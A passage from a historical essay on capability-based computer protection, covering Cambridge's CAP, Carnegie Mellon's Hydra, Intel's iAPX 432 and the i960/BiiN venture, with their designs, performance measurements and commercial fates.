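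The chain also helped with moving segments to disk. Every process's route to a given segment passed through the same capability at the Master Coordinator's level. To remove the segment from memory, the Master Coordinator damaged that capability. The next attempt to reach the segment failed, which prompted the operating system to bring it back.

### Why capabilities did not travel between processes

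The program's capability in the table refers to entry 20 of its own process's list. Entry 20 of another process's list might describe a different object, so a capability copied there could give access to the wrong one. Programs therefore could not copy capabilities directly from one process to another. Privileged system software had to add an entry to the receiving process's list and create a new capability that referred to it. The designers accepted this because they expected programs to pass capabilities mostly between protected procedures in the same process, where one instruction could copy them.

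Enter capabilities caused a more serious problem. Suppose a parent process gave its child an enter capability for a procedure that produced statistics from a confidential table. If a device signal interrupted the child during a call to that procedure, CAP saved the contents of the child's registers in memory that the parent could read. Those registers might contain confidential data. A user could write both processes, make the child call the procedure repeatedly, and look through the register contents saved at each interruption.

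Wilkes and Needham worried more about software errors and hardware faults than about such deliberate spying, but they still judged that enter capabilities could not safely pass down the tree. This made the original plan unworkable, because programs reached the file system and other services through enter capabilities. A process that could not receive any would have had almost as few services as a program on a bare machine.

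In 1977, Needham and Walker still considered it an advantage that users could build their own operating systems at a third level of the process hierarchy. By 1979, Wilkes and Needham had concluded that the hierarchy would not work. CAP only ever used two levels, with the Master Coordinator at the top and all other processes directly below it. The team considered putting users' processes a level below the system's own, but decided that this would increase the amount of trusted software and make system services slower to reach.

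The machine still had to follow the longer chain of references that the tree required. The capability unit also had to hold translations for the resource lists and capability segments along the chain, which left fewer of its 64 registers for the segments that programs used. Because each protected procedure had its own name for a shared segment, a commonly used part of the language library could occupy several registers. Wilkes and Needham had expected 64 registers to be more than enough, but found them only adequate.

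### Garbage collection on CAP

CAP had the same difficulty as System 250 in reusing table entries, but mostly within one process at a time. Copying or overwriting a capability left no record, so a process's resource list gradually filled with unused entries. When the list was full, a system procedure searched that process's protection domains and freed every entry that no capability referred to. The search was small enough for the process to wait until it finished.

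The system counted how many resource lists referred to each segment shared between processes. It also counted references from directories, to decide which objects to keep on disk. Counting fails when references form a loop. If two directories contain each other and nothing else refers to them, each still has a count of one, although no user can reach either. A background program therefore worked outwards from the master directory to find unreachable directories. It typically scanned ten directories a minute, and garbage seldom lasted longer than an hour or two.

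Wilkes and Needham saw a trade-off that applies to every capability system. Recording each copy of a capability slows down an operation that programs perform constantly, but recording none can make later searches for the copies take just as much time. They opposed tagged memory partly because they expected that managing capabilities scattered through memory would require extensive searches.

### What protected procedures cost

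CAP's `ENTER` instruction gave a protected procedure new capability segments for its code, its workspace and any object it managed. The caller passed capabilities as arguments in a separate segment. `ENTER` hid the caller's other private capabilities, so it avoided the leak in Plessey's `CALL`. Cambridge built the operating system almost entirely from such procedures, which were typically about 200 lines long.

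Douglas Cook measured this overhead in *In Support of Domain Structure for Operating Systems* (1979). Switching to another domain and back took 0.24 milliseconds, 20 times as long as an ordinary procedure call, which took 12 microseconds.

Cook argued that the ratio alone was misleading, because a conventional computer also switches modes when a program calls the operating system. He thought the fair comparison was how many more switches CAP made. He counted them for two heavily used programs, a compiler and Genesis, which generated CAP's operating system.

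| | Compiler | Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the operating system | 11,786 | 1,733 |
| Further domain switches during those calls | 2,810 | 6,135 |
| Further switches per call | 0.24 | 3.54 |

At 0.24 milliseconds each, the further switches would have taken about 0.7 seconds for the compiler and 1.5 seconds for Genesis. Cook does not give the programs' total running times, so these figures do not give a percentage slowdown. His comparison also treats the first switch in each call as equivalent to a conventional change of mode, although he acknowledges that CAP's switch was more complicated. However, CAP's operating system had less checking to do on the arguments that programs passed to it.

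Cook concluded that switching overhead need not unduly constrain a designer's choice of domains, but noted that he had tested only one system. The evidence supports him about calls, but it does not cover the design's other overheads. For example, the microprogram was larger and slower than it might have been because Needham and Walker made sure that it would behave correctly even if the operating system's own data was wrong.

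Creating protected objects also involved a lot of overhead, because each one needed its own instance of the protected procedure that managed it, along with the associated records. According to Levy, the operating system avoided this overhead for many of its own objects by using "software capabilities". The hardware protected these from forgery, but operating system procedures interpreted them.

### The builders' judgments

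The programmers of CAP's operating system felt that its small domains made their work easier. When a procedure tried to access something it shouldn't, the hardware usually stopped it at once. If data became corrupt, the programmers had to examine only the procedures with capabilities for it. The software also became more modular than Wilkes and Needham had expected. A procedure's description listed everything it needed to run, so the team could easily turn a service from a procedure into a separate process. Programmers began using protected procedures even for jobs that didn't need protection, such as looking up the text of an error message.

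Even so, the team fell short of least authority. The hardware made narrow access possible, but someone still had to decide what each procedure needed and keep that decision up to date. Cook examined the operating system's protection for his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of a protection system* (1978), and Wilkes and Needham report that he found many procedures with more access than they needed. One cause was the procedure that managed objects' permanent names. Programmers had kept adding functions to it without separating the privileges each required. By the time they noticed, all the programs that relied on it were working, and nobody had much reason to change them. The other cause was a segment of capabilities that every procedure could use, including one that revealed the current user's name. Wilkes and Needham said they would use this segment less in a new version.

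CAP also had no general way to revoke a capability. Once someone had saved one in a directory, the original owner could not withdraw it or destroy the object, because the file system kept every object that a saved capability referred to. Wilkes and Needham thought tracking every copy would require too much overhead, and doubted whether revocation was necessary. They suggested capabilities that users could not save, which would expire at the end of a session.

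### What the two machines established

System 250 showed that a company could build and sell a computer that checked capabilities on every memory access, and that the military would use it for work where failures mattered. CAP provides better evidence about general computing because it ran compilers, a file system and programs written by people who had not built the machine. Its operating system was divided into far smaller domains than a conventional machine allowed. Of the two machines, only CAP has published measurements like Cook's.

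Neither machine had to win customers from an established general-purpose system. Plessey sold a specialised controller, and CAP was a single laboratory computer with software written for it. The two projects therefore could not show whether ordinary buyers would pay for capabilities or give up existing programs to get them.

CAP's worst problems came from its process tree, which System 250 did not have. Andrew Herbert of the Cambridge laboratory designed a replacement in which capabilities referred to one central table, much as Plessey's did, so they had the same meaning in every process. He could try this without building a new computer because CAP's microprogram implemented enough of the protection scheme. Levy reports that Herbert's version ran and corrected some of the original's faults.

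## Hydra: capabilities in software on ordinary processors, 1971 to 1981

Plessey and Cambridge designed processors that checked capabilities, but Carnegie Mellon University began Hydra in 1971 on commercial minicomputers that could not. Hydra's kernel therefore checked them in software, as the CAL-TSS kernel had. Wulf, Levin and Harbison (1981) recall in *HYDRA/C.mmp* that they and their colleagues started the project to find out whether many cheap processors sharing one memory could make a useful general-purpose computer, not to study protection.

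The computer, C.mmp, connected up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers to a shared memory. A central switch let all 16 access the memory at once if each used a different part of it. The builders estimated that a copy with 16 processors would cost about $500,000, not counting disks and other peripherals. They modified the processors only slightly, mainly to stop users' programs from changing the settings that determined which memory the programs could reach.

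Nobody yet knew which operating system services would suit such a machine, so the team decided to build only a kernel and let ordinary users write the rest. Two users could then run different file systems at once, each tuned to its owner's work. These services would need protection from their users and from each other. Ranking them by privilege would not work, because there was no reason for one user's file system to outrank another's. The team adopted Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities and added Anita Jones's 1971 proposal to let users define new types of object, which the kernel would protect like its own.

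### Objects and their types

Every Hydra object had a 64-bit identifier, a type and contents. The kernel made the identifier from the time on a clock shared by all the processors, a processor number and a system version number. It never reused an identifier, so Hydra avoided the danger that Plessey faced in reusing its 16-bit table numbers. A program that learned an object's identifier still needed a capability to use the object.

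An object's contents consist of a data part and a C-list, either of which can be empty. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) says that tagged memory could have let the team mix data and capabilities, but the PDP-11 had no tags. Because any object can have a C-list, users can build new kinds of objects out of existing ones. A directory, for example, can keep names in its data part and the matching capabilities in its C-list. The kernel moves objects between memory and disk with their C-lists intact, which the CAL-TSS kernel could not do.

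Hydra represents each type as an object. A programmer defines a new type by asking the kernel to create a type object, whose identifier marks every object of that type. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) counts Hydra among the first major systems organised around objects in this way.

Each capability has 24 rights bits. Sixteen cover operations that apply to any object, such as reading its data part or copying a capability out of its C-list. Whoever defines the object's type decides what the other eight mean. *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) gives the example of a researcher who shares an annotated bibliography that includes his cryptic notes on colleagues' papers. He can define separate rights to update the bibliography, print it, print it without the notes, and erase it. If he shared it as an ordinary file, anyone with permission to read the file could read the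 notes.

### A mailbox that only its manager can open

When a program calls a protected procedure, the kernel creates an object called a local name space, whose C-list defines the protection domain for that call. The kernel fills this C-list with the procedure's own capabilities and those the caller passes as arguments. For each argument, the procedure's author supplies a template that specifies the required type and rights. An amplification template also lists rights that the kernel adds to the procedure's copy of the capability, even if the caller's copy lacks them.

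In their 1981 book, Wulf and colleagues give the code for a type called Box, which is in effect a mailbox with room for one capability. Suppose Ben writes it. He supplies two procedures, `Deposit` and `Withdraw`, and defines a right for each. He also lets anyone create a box, but the capability that the creator receives has no rights to read or change the box's contents directly. Ann creates a box and gives Carl a copy of her capability without the withdraw right. Carl then calls `Deposit` to send her a report:

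1. The kernel creates a local name space and copies into it a capability for `Deposit`'s code.
2. It compares Carl's capability for the box with an amplification template. The object must be a box, and the capability must include the deposit right and a general right to modify the object.
3. It adds a new capability for the same box to the local name space, this time with the rights to read and change the box's C-list.
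4. It checks Carl's capability for the report against another template, which accepts any type of object, and adds that capability too.
5. `Deposit` puts the capability for the report in the box, replacing anything already there. It asks the kernel to save the box on disk, so that a crash can't undo the deposit, and returns.
6. The kernel destroys the local name space, including the more powerful capability for the box.

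| Right to the box | Ann | Carl | `Deposit`, during the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | yes | yes | yes |
| Withdraw | yes | no | yes |
| Read or change the C-list directly | no | no | yes |

Ann gets the report by calling `Withdraw`, which takes the capability out of the box and returns it to her. She can't open the box any other way, even though she created it. Ben must keep his amplification template private, because anyone who had it could open any box they held a suitable capability for. He must also protect the type object, because a program could use it to make another such template.

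On CAP, every protected object needed its own instance of the procedure that managed it. In Hydra, one `Deposit` procedure served every box, because the caller passed the box as an argument. `Deposit` had no access to any box until a caller passed it one.

### Lending a capability for one call

A caller may want to lend a capability to a procedure without letting the procedure keep or share it. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, Ben's procedure kept its access to Ann's readings after the call. Hydra destroys the local name space when a procedure returns, but by then the procedure could have saved a copy of the capability in an object it shares with someone else.

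To prevent this, the kernel defines an "environment right". A procedure can use a capability that lacks this right and pass it as an argument to other procedures, but cannot store it outside the local name space, so all copies disappear by the time the original call returns. The restriction also applies to capabilities the procedure obtains through the one it borrowed. If Ann lends a directory without this right, the procedure cannot keep a capability it finds there. Carl's capability for the report had to include the environment right, because `Deposit` stored it in the box.

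The environment right limits the spread of a capability, but a procedure that can read an object can still copy its data into a new object and share the copy. Hydra used another restriction to confine the information itself. Cohen and Jefferson give the example of a man who wants a program to complete his tax form but fears that it will send details of his income to a spy. He calls the program through a capability that lacks what the finished system called the "unconfined right". The kernel then removes modification rights from every capability the program brings with it. The program can write only to objects the man passed to it and to new ones it creates, and it cannot leave a new object where the spy could find it.

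These restrictions would be useless if a procedure could undo them with an amplification template. The kernel therefore never adds the environment, unconfined or modify rights through amplification. If a user lists a file with a program that might have a bug, she can withhold the modify right so that the program cannot damage the file, even if the program is part of the file system. The same rule prevents the file system from reorganising the file's internal layout during the call, even if doing so might make later calls faster.

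Cohen and Jefferson acknowledged that confinement did not block covert channels, such as signalling through patterns of memory use. Confinement also made billing awkward, because the amount on a bill could encode secret information, so they suggested fixed prices. They also designed a way to revoke capabilities through intermediary objects, but the team had not finished building it in 1975.

Six years later, Wulf and colleagues judged the environment and unconfined rights "probably not worth the bother". They wrote that simpler methods could often achieve the same effect, and that the two rights did not completely solve the problems they were meant for. They would have preferred a single right that covered the most common cases.

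### What use C.mmp got

By the spring of 1975, a version with six processors was in daily use. It had 16 by 1977, but the team removed the five oldest the next year because they had become unreliable. Researchers used the machine to write parallel programs and measure their performance. They could program in Algol 68, Fortran, C and a language called L*. Two directory systems, two command languages and two schedulers ran side by side on the same kernel without special arrangements, which had been a central aim. Wulf and colleagues found such services much easier to build on Hydra than on a conventional system, though they were assessing their own work.

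The university shut C.mmp down in March 1980 to make room for new projects. Its builders had two chronic complaints about the hardware. A single faulty peripheral could stop the whole machine, and the PDP-11's 16-bit address let a program address only 64 kilobytes at a time. The team had expected to divide large programs into small processes that would fit, but found that even the divided programs usually needed to address large amounts of data.

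Hydra's builders also regretted becoming so absorbed in the kernel's design that they neglected other parts of the system, much as the Berkeley team had mistaken a kernel for an operating system. They never thought the command language through, partly because any user could supposedly write a better one. Much of the other software ordinary users needed, such as debuggers and editors, arrived too late. The builders thought they would have learned more by designing the system for a narrower purpose.

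They also found the protection scheme more detailed than programmers wanted. Seven rights controlled access to an object's contents, but programmers defining new types granted either all of them or none, so one right would have been enough. Amplification templates let a programmer give each procedure only the extra rights it needed, yet most procedures received every right available. The `Deposit` procedure in the book receives the right to withdraw, which it never uses. Cook had found similar excess on CAP. The Hydra team was less troubled, arguing that users have to trust the code that manages a type anyway.

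### Why a call was expensive

As early as 1974, Wulf and the other Hydra builders wrote that a protected procedure call had considerably more overhead than a Fortran subroutine call. They did not expect programmers to use protected calls for small functions such as a sine until better hardware was available.

Neither their paper nor Cohen and Jefferson's includes timings, but the speed of the processors allows a rough comparison with CAP. Each PDP-11/40 executed about 270,000 instructions per second, or about 65 in the 0.24 milliseconds that CAP needed to enter and leave a protected procedure. That was probably too few for a Hydra call, during which the kernel had to create an object, copy a C-list into it, check every argument against a template, and destroy the object afterwards.

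Cohen and Jefferson attribute the cost to hardware limitations and "certain design flaws", but do not say how much each contributed. The PDP-11 had no instructions for handling capabilities, so the kernel carried out each step in software. The hardware also could not make an object's data part directly addressable, so a program had to ask the kernel for a copy to read even one word of it. On the design side, a Hydra procedure object combined the procedure's own capabilities with the description of its arguments. CAL-TSS had kept these separate, and Cohen and Jefferson had come to think, partly for efficiency, that Hydra should have done so too.

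### How expensive calls produce large domains

Cohen and Jefferson thought that every procedure, even one that calculates a square root, should ideally run with the least access it needs. In practice, Hydra's users made a routine into a protected procedure only if its author or its callers needed the protection, or if the routine was so large, like an entire compiler, that the overhead of the call hardly mattered.

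If a programmer is willing to spend a tenth of a program's running time on switching domains, the work done in each call must take nine times as long as the switch. At CAP's speed, that is about 2.2 milliseconds of work per call. If switching took ten times as long, each call would need about 22 milliseconds. The easiest way to put more work into each call is to combine several routines in one domain.

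The combined domain must have every capability that any of its routines needs. If a compiler is divided into small domains, only the routine that collects statistics needs access to the statistics file, and only the routine that produces the finished program needs to write to the output file. If the compiler is a single domain, its parts are not protected from each other, so a bug in any of them can damage both files. The rest of the system is still protected from the compiler.

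This gives up much of the practical benefit of capabilities. In *Operating System Structures to Support Security and Reliable Software* (1976), a survey for the National Bureau of Standards, Theodore Linden argues that small domains can confine the effects of an error to the module where it occurs. That would make testing and debugging easier, which he notes often account for half of a program's cost.

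Experience on CAP also supports this explanation, since calls there were fast enough for programmers to use small protected procedures freely. The two systems differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of speed. But Cohen and Jefferson say that Hydra's users made their choices because switching was slow.

Slow calls also made the kernel larger. The team wanted users to write their own schedulers, but calling a user's program for every scheduling decision would have taken too long. Instead, the user's program set priorities and time limits, and the kernel made the rapid decisions. Ports, which programs used to exchange messages, could have been a user-defined type like Box, but the team put them in the kernel for efficiency. Each built-in type added to the code that every user had to trust. Wulf and colleagues later concluded that the kernel had too many of these types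 and that better hardware could have helped them remove many.

In 1981, Hydra's designers still believed that hardware or microcode could make protected procedures practical for even the smallest routines. Intel tried this in the iAPX 432, which borrowed heavily from Hydra. EROS later achieved fast calls in software on an ordinary processor.

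## Intel's iAPX 432, 1975 to 1986

Intel began designing the iAPX 432 in 1975, while Carnegie Mellon was still adding features to Hydra. In *The Intel iAPX 432*, Levy describes the 432 as an attempt to build a system much like Hydra in silicon. Unlike Plessey and Cambridge, Intel meant to sell its capability processor to other manufacturers for general use, so the 432 had to compete with conventional chips on speed and price.

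### What Intel hoped for

In 1975 Intel's main processor was the 8080, an 8-bit chip that hobbyists were building into small computers. Shirriff (2023), in *The Complex History of Intel i960 RISC*, recounts that most chip makers were adding features from larger computers a few at a time, but Intel wanted to go straight to a 32-bit "micro-mainframe". To save programmers work, its engineers also moved jobs that an operating system normally does, such as scheduling programs and passing messages between them, into the processor.

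In 1979 Intel chose Ada as the 432's main programming language. The US Department of Defense was developing Ada for embedded systems, and Ada's supporters expected it to dominate the 1980s. Intel also wrote the 432's operating system, iMAX, in Ada.

Intel's data sheet, *iAPX 43201 iAPX 43202 VLSI General Data Processor* (1981), advertised "capability-based addressing and protection" alongside improved programmer productivity. In a guide for managers, Intel (1981) named the products it expected customers to build with the 432, including office workstations, factory information systems, telephone switches and transaction processing systems.

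The work went slowly, and after a couple of years Intel realised it needed something to sell against Zilog and Motorola in the meantime. It quickly designed a simpler 16-bit processor, the 8086, and released it in 1978.

The 432 followed in 1981. Its processor was too complex for one chip, so Intel split it across two, one to decode instructions and one to execute them. A third chip connected the system to its input and output devices, which a conventional processor such as an 8086 controlled. One system could have up to six of these processors in total. According to Levy, designing and laying out the three chips took more than 100 person-years.

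### Processors and processes as objects

The 432 represents everything as an object, including its own hardware. Each processor has a processor object that records its state and holds a queue of process objects, which represent the work waiting to run. The processor takes its next job from the queue without help from the operating system. Intel promised in its data sheet that software would not depend on the number of processors in a system. Processes exchange messages through port objects, and sending a message takes one machine instruction.

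Intel called its capabilities access descriptors. In the first version of the architecture, each segment held either capabilities or data, an arrangement Fabry had criticised because most objects need both. Later versions gave every segment a capability part and a data part, which grew in opposite directions from a dividing line. Each part had its own length, and ordinary instructions worked only on the data part. A program could copy a capability's bits into the data part to inspect them, but could not use the copy as a capability.

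### Following one memory reference

A capability on the 432 has 32 bits. Twenty-four of them form two 12-bit numbers that locate the object, and the remaining eight hold access rights and flags. A program specifies where a capability is stored instead of loading it into a register, as on System 250. The program can directly use the capabilities in four objects, called its "environments". Environment 0 belongs to the current procedure call, and the program chooses the other three with an `ENTER ENVIRONMENT` instruction.

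Suppose a payroll program wants byte 10 of an employee's record, whose data part is 40 bytes long. The capability for the record is at position 3 in environment 1. With invented numbers, the processor does the following:

1. It takes two things from the instruction: the capability's location (environment 1, position 3) and the byte's position in the record (10).
2. It reads the capability, which contains a right to read and the numbers 7 and 52.
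3. It reads entry 7 of the Object Table Directory, the one such directory in the system. This entry gives the location of an object table.
4. It reads entry 52 of that object table. This is the record's object descriptor, which holds the record's starting address, its type and the length of each part.
5. It checks that the capability permits reading and that byte 10 lies within the 40-byte data part.
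6. It adds 10 to the starting address and reads the byte.

The processor may therefore read memory four times to get one byte. Levy considers the two table lookups comparable to the overhead of conventional virtual memory, which also translates addresses through tables. Reading the capability is an extra step. Small on-chip caches store recent translations, so the processor can skip most of this work when it refers to the same object again.

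System 250 had a single central table with room for 65,536 entries. The 432 usually gave each process its own object table, and only the directory that listed those tables always had to stay in main memory. With 4,096 possible tables of 4,096 entries each, a system could have about 16.8 million objects. But no segment could hold more than 64 kilobytes of data, and a program could not move from one segment into the next just by increasing an address. The compiler had to split anything larger across segments and generate special code to reach the pieces.

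### A new context for every call

The `CALL` instruction creates a context object, the equivalent of Hydra's local name space. The context contains the procedure's stack and capabilities for its caller, its arguments, its constants and its "domain", which on the 432 is an object that lists the procedures and private data of one module.

Ben's mailbox shows how this supports protected procedures. Ben puts `Deposit` and `Withdraw` in the public section of a domain object, and a type control object for mailboxes in the private section. He then gives Ann and Carl a "refinement", a capability that covers only the public section. When Carl calls `Deposit` through the refinement, the processor gives the new context a capability for the whole domain. `Deposit` can then execute `AMPLIFY RIGHTS` with the type control object and Carl's restricted capability for the mailbox. If the types match, the processor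 produces a capability with enough rights to open the mailbox.

The operating system manages its own types in the same way. Its code runs in no special mode, and its authority comes from the type control objects it holds. Hydra distinguished the kernel's built-in types from user-defined types, but on the 432, Levy notes, programmers can add types using the same mechanisms as the system's designers.

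Hydra's users could avoid the overhead of a protected call by writing an ordinary subroutine. The 432 created a new context on every call, even when one procedure called another in the same module. Those two procedures could reach nearly the same objects, so the new context added overhead but very little protection.

On early prototypes `CALL` took 300 microseconds, largely because the processor had to allocate memory for the context. Intel later had the operating system prepare a chain of contexts for each process in advance, which cut the time to under 100 microseconds. CAP took 240 microseconds to enter and leave a protected procedure, but only 12 for an ordinary call. The 432's call was reasonably fast for a protected call, but probably very slow for the ordinary calls that programs mostly make.

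The 432 cleaned up short-lived objects better than its predecessors did. Each object had a level number, normally the depth of the procedure call that created it. The processor prevented programs from storing a capability for a level 5 object in an object at level 4 or below. When the level 5 procedure returned, nothing that outlived its objects could hold a capability for them, so the system could reclaim their memory immediately. Only objects that a program deliberately created for longer use needed a garbage collector.

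### Instructions of 6 to 321 bits

A 432 instruction could be anywhere from 6 to 321 bits long and could begin at any bit within a byte, whereas most processors use instructions that fill a whole number of bytes. The first field specified how many operands the instruction had and how large they were. Later fields specified where to find the operands and what to do with them.

This encoding kept common cases short. For example, an operand on the stack needed no bits to describe its location. Describing the location of an array element could take many bits, because the instruction might have to specify the capability for the array, the array's position in its segment, the capability for the segment containing the index, and the index's position in that segment.

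The 432 had no general-purpose registers for data, and its stack was in memory, so programs stored even temporary results there. Instructions could not contain constants, apart from a couple of very common values. To add 7 to a number, a program had to fetch the 7 from its module's segment of constants.

### Ten to twenty times as long as a VAX

A student project at Berkeley showed how slow the machine was. *A Performance Evaluation of the Intel iAPX 432* (Hansen et al., 1982) compared it with the Motorola 68000, Intel's own 8086 and the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock et al., 1985) reports that the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX on small test programs. Shirriff adds that it was also slower than the 8086, which was Intel's stopgap for the 432.

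These tests predate the improvements in the 432's third release. Smith (2001), in *Intel iAPX-432 Micromainframe*, a collector's history, dates the release 3.2 chips to August 1983. The first chips ran at 4 MHz, although an Intel paper suggests the original target was 10 MHz. The fastest chips Intel sold ran at 8 MHz.

The choice of test programs also affected the results. One of them, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, consists mostly of procedure calls, the operation at which the 432 was worst. Intel had designed the machine for large systems with many processes and processors, and small single programs did not use those features.

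The results became evidence in a wider dispute over processor design. Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere were promoting reduced instruction set computers (RISC), which have a small set of simple, fast instructions. The 432 was an obvious example of the opposite approach. Robert Colwell, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to know which of its features had made it slow.

### Colwell's dissection

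Colwell used an Intel simulator that recorded what the processor did in every clock cycle. The simulator was too unwieldy for large programs, so he also worked with small benchmarks. His 1985 article with Hitchcock and others gave early results, and a 1988 paper, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*, extended them. Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarises the later estimates.

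| Cause | Estimated effect | Year |
|---|---|---|
| The Ada compiler did almost no optimisation. It changed environments unnecessarily and repeated expensive calculations. | 25 to 35 percent of throughput lost | 1988 |
| The instruction set had other weaknesses. | a further 5 to 10 percent lost | 1988 |
| Every procedure call created a protected context. | the Dhrystone benchmark would run 20 percent faster with unprotected calls where suitable | 1985 |
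| The chip had no data registers, data cache or constants in its instructions. Addresses and data shared 16 pins, and the standard development system had a slow bus. | 25 to 40 percent of the processor's time spent waiting for memory | 1985 |
| Instructions could begin at any bit, so the decoder had to work through their fields in order. | 3 percent of time spent waiting for the decoder | 1985 |

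One cannot simply add these figures, because the causes overlap. A better compiler, for example, would also have reduced the number of memory references. The decoder's share would have grown as the other delays shrank.

Accounts also differ over who was responsible for the slow calls. Bryan Cantrill, a systems programmer who reviewed the 1988 paper about twenty years later in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, blames the compiler for placing every function in its own environment, and includes this in the 25 to 35 percent. The 1985 article blames the processor's designers for giving users no choice about receiving a new context. Levy's description of `CALL` supports the article, although the compiler made matters worse by changing environments unnecessarily.

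Some critics, including Gordon Bell, a leading designer at the VAX's manufacturer, thought that the 432's elaborate addressing must have crippled its performance. The chip's address cache had only four entries, compared with 64 on CAP, and Colwell wrote in 1995 that a miss led to a search through seven levels of indirection. But Colwell's simulations never showed the effect Bell expected, and he concluded that the cache was large enough. His benchmarks were small and probably used few objects at a time, so this finding may not hold for large programs.

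By the 1988 estimates, the compiler and the instruction set together reduced the 432's throughput by 30 to 45 percent, so repairing both would have made it 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. The VAX was at least ten times as fast as the 432, so the 1988 paper also considered further changes, including data registers, 32-bit buses and a cache for capabilities. According to Smotherman, it found that even with all these repairs and changes, the 432's style of object orientation would still slow the machine by a factor of two to three.

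That remainder is the best available estimate of how much the 432's protection slowed it down. A buyer would have noticed that it took two or three times as long as an otherwise similar chip. But the estimate covers Intel's whole object model, including a new context for every call, not just the capability checks on each memory reference.

### Bad execution or a bad idea

Colwell concluded that people had blamed capabilities and objects for ordinary engineering mistakes. In 1995 he wrote that the 432 was slow because it "got some basic things wrong", not because it was object-oriented. When another engineer suggested that his work was Carnegie Mellon defending its own ideas, he replied that he had studied the chip to find out why such a radical design had gone so wrong. Intel later hired him, and he helped design its successful Pentium Pro.

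His 1985 article also describes a benefit of the 432's ambitious design. Intel engineers had shown that its built-in instructions for communication between processes were much faster than equivalent software, an advantage the small benchmarks did not measure.

Cantrill accepts Colwell's measurements but rejects separating the concept from its execution, as Colwell does. The object model took up much of the chip, and presumably much of the engineers' attention and budget. Cantrill argues that the designers' rigid devotion to their concept led Intel to give up more traditional features, including a data cache, an instruction cache and registers.

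Some of the table's entries fit his argument better than others. Registers and caches need space on a chip, and the 432 already needed two chips. Limited chip space doesn't explain the compiler's faults, and capabilities don't require instructions that begin in the middle of a byte. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, writes that the limited size of chips in the late 1970s forced some of the choices, while others apparently came from poor analysis.

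Intel's next capability processor, the i960 of 1988, had a large set of registers, an instruction cache and an object model close to the 432's, all on one chip. Seven years of progress in manufacturing had made room for all three. This is only partial evidence, but it suggests that Cantrill is right about what a designer could fit on a chip in 1981, and that Colwell is right that the object model did not rule out registers and caches in principle.

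### A rebuilt 432 in 2026

In May 2026, Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* reported that an engineer who goes by MarkTheQuasiEngineer had built a small computer around the two original processor chips, with a modern programmable chip to handle input and output. He wrote a program by hand that calculated 2,048 digits of pi. An 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long.

His result reverses the order that Hansen and colleagues found, but the two tests ran different workloads. In a comment below the article, the engineer explained that his program stayed in a single context and that he had optimised parts of it by hand, so it avoided both the repeated procedure calls and the compiler. He suspects that the 432's reputation owes more to poor compilation than to the basic design.

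David Chisnall, one of CHERI's developers, called the benchmark misleading in a discussion of the article. He argued that calculating pi is almost entirely arithmetic and involves no memory management. He thinks Intel's real mistake was to build high-level operations into the processor without working closely enough with compiler writers. A compiler can rearrange and combine simple instructions to save work, but it cannot optimise what happens inside one complex instruction. On this view, even a better compiler could have helped only to a limited extent.

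The arithmetic may also have favoured the 432, which had instructions for 32-bit numbers, while the 8086 had to handle them 16 bits at a time. Still, the program fetched its data from memory through capabilities, so the result shows that the capability checks did not by themselves make the 432 slower than the 8086. It does not show how the chip would have performed on programs that call many procedures, use many objects or create new ones, which Intel had designed it to run.

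### How the product fared

Few customers bought the 432. Levy counts just over 100 systems at universities and other customers by 1983. He partly blames Intel for marketing it too eagerly before the hardware and software were ready. The first release had bugs that made some features unusable, including the one that divided a processor's time among processes.

Many companies evaluated the chip. An engineer commenting on Hackaday's article recalled that his employer, a supplier of government systems, designed a 432 board to test the chip with Ada but never took the project beyond research. Smith knows of only one commercial product from outside Intel, a set of boards from the English company High Integrity Systems.

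Existing software was another obstacle. In a forum thread titled *iAPX432*, a former student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recalled that Intel gave the university iAPX 432 systems in about 1981 and that a seminar met to decide how to use them. Nobody could see how to move Unix to a machine with capability-based addressing, and the department lacked the resources to write a new operating system. He thinks the machines sat unused.

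In 1981, the year Intel released the 432, IBM chose the 8088, a version of the stopgap 8086 with a narrower bus, for its Personal Computer. Intel saw this as one sale among many. Its vice president Bill Davidow later said, "We didn't realize it was the only win." In its 1981 annual report, Intel instead celebrated the arrival of the "Micromainframe".

The third release of the 432 was faster, and by early 1984 Intel was selling the slowest version of the two-chip processor for $169 in large quantities. Smith judges the improvements "too little too late". Intel discontinued the 432 in 1986. Colwell later estimated that it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

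### BiiN and the thirty-third bit

Intel kept working on capabilities after the 432 failed to sell. In the early 1980s it had three unrelated 32-bit processors in development: a successor to the 432, a design resembling the VAX, and the 386, which would extend the 8086 line. A task force tried to choose one, but instead merged the first two into the project that became the i960 and let the 386 continue. Members of the 386 team felt they were the "stepchild" and that the i960 had the company's attention.

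In 1983 Intel partnered with the German company Siemens to build computers that would keep running when parts failed. Intel would supply the hardware and Siemens the software. Many of the Intel staff came from the 432 project and wanted to keep its architecture, and they worked in the same building as the i960's designers. According to Smith, the partners used the final version of the 432 to develop their software while they waited for the new chip.

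The i960 kept the 432's object model but protected capabilities differently, using tagged memory. Each 32-bit word had a 33rd bit as its tag, and only a privileged instruction could create a capability from scratch. As on the 432, each capability held rights and referred to an object table that gave the object's location, size and type. For ordinary work, the i960 had simple, fixed-length instructions that operated on registers.

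Intel sold the i960 in four versions. The simplest was a plain RISC processor, and only the most advanced, the XA, offered capabilities. Intel at first reserved the XA for its venture with Siemens. Shirriff found that all four versions used the same die, so a customer who paid $174 for the basic one received the circuits for capabilities but could not use them.

The partners turned that venture into a separate company, BiiN, in 1988. Its smaller computer served 50 users and cost from $43,000 to $80,000. The larger one could handle up to 1,000 terminals and cost as much as $815,000. BiiN's operating system was compatible with Unix, which participants in the Santa Barbara seminar had thought impractical on the 432, but the software contained 2 million lines of Ada.

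Intel and Siemens closed BiiN in 1989, 15 months after creating it, as profit came to look less likely. They had spent $430 million and 1,700 person-years on it. Shirriff quotes a verdict that the market for fault-tolerant Unix workstations was "approximately nil". BiiN closed too soon to show whether customers would have objected to the capabilities themselves, and most of what it offered, including its price and fault tolerance, limited it to a small market anyway.

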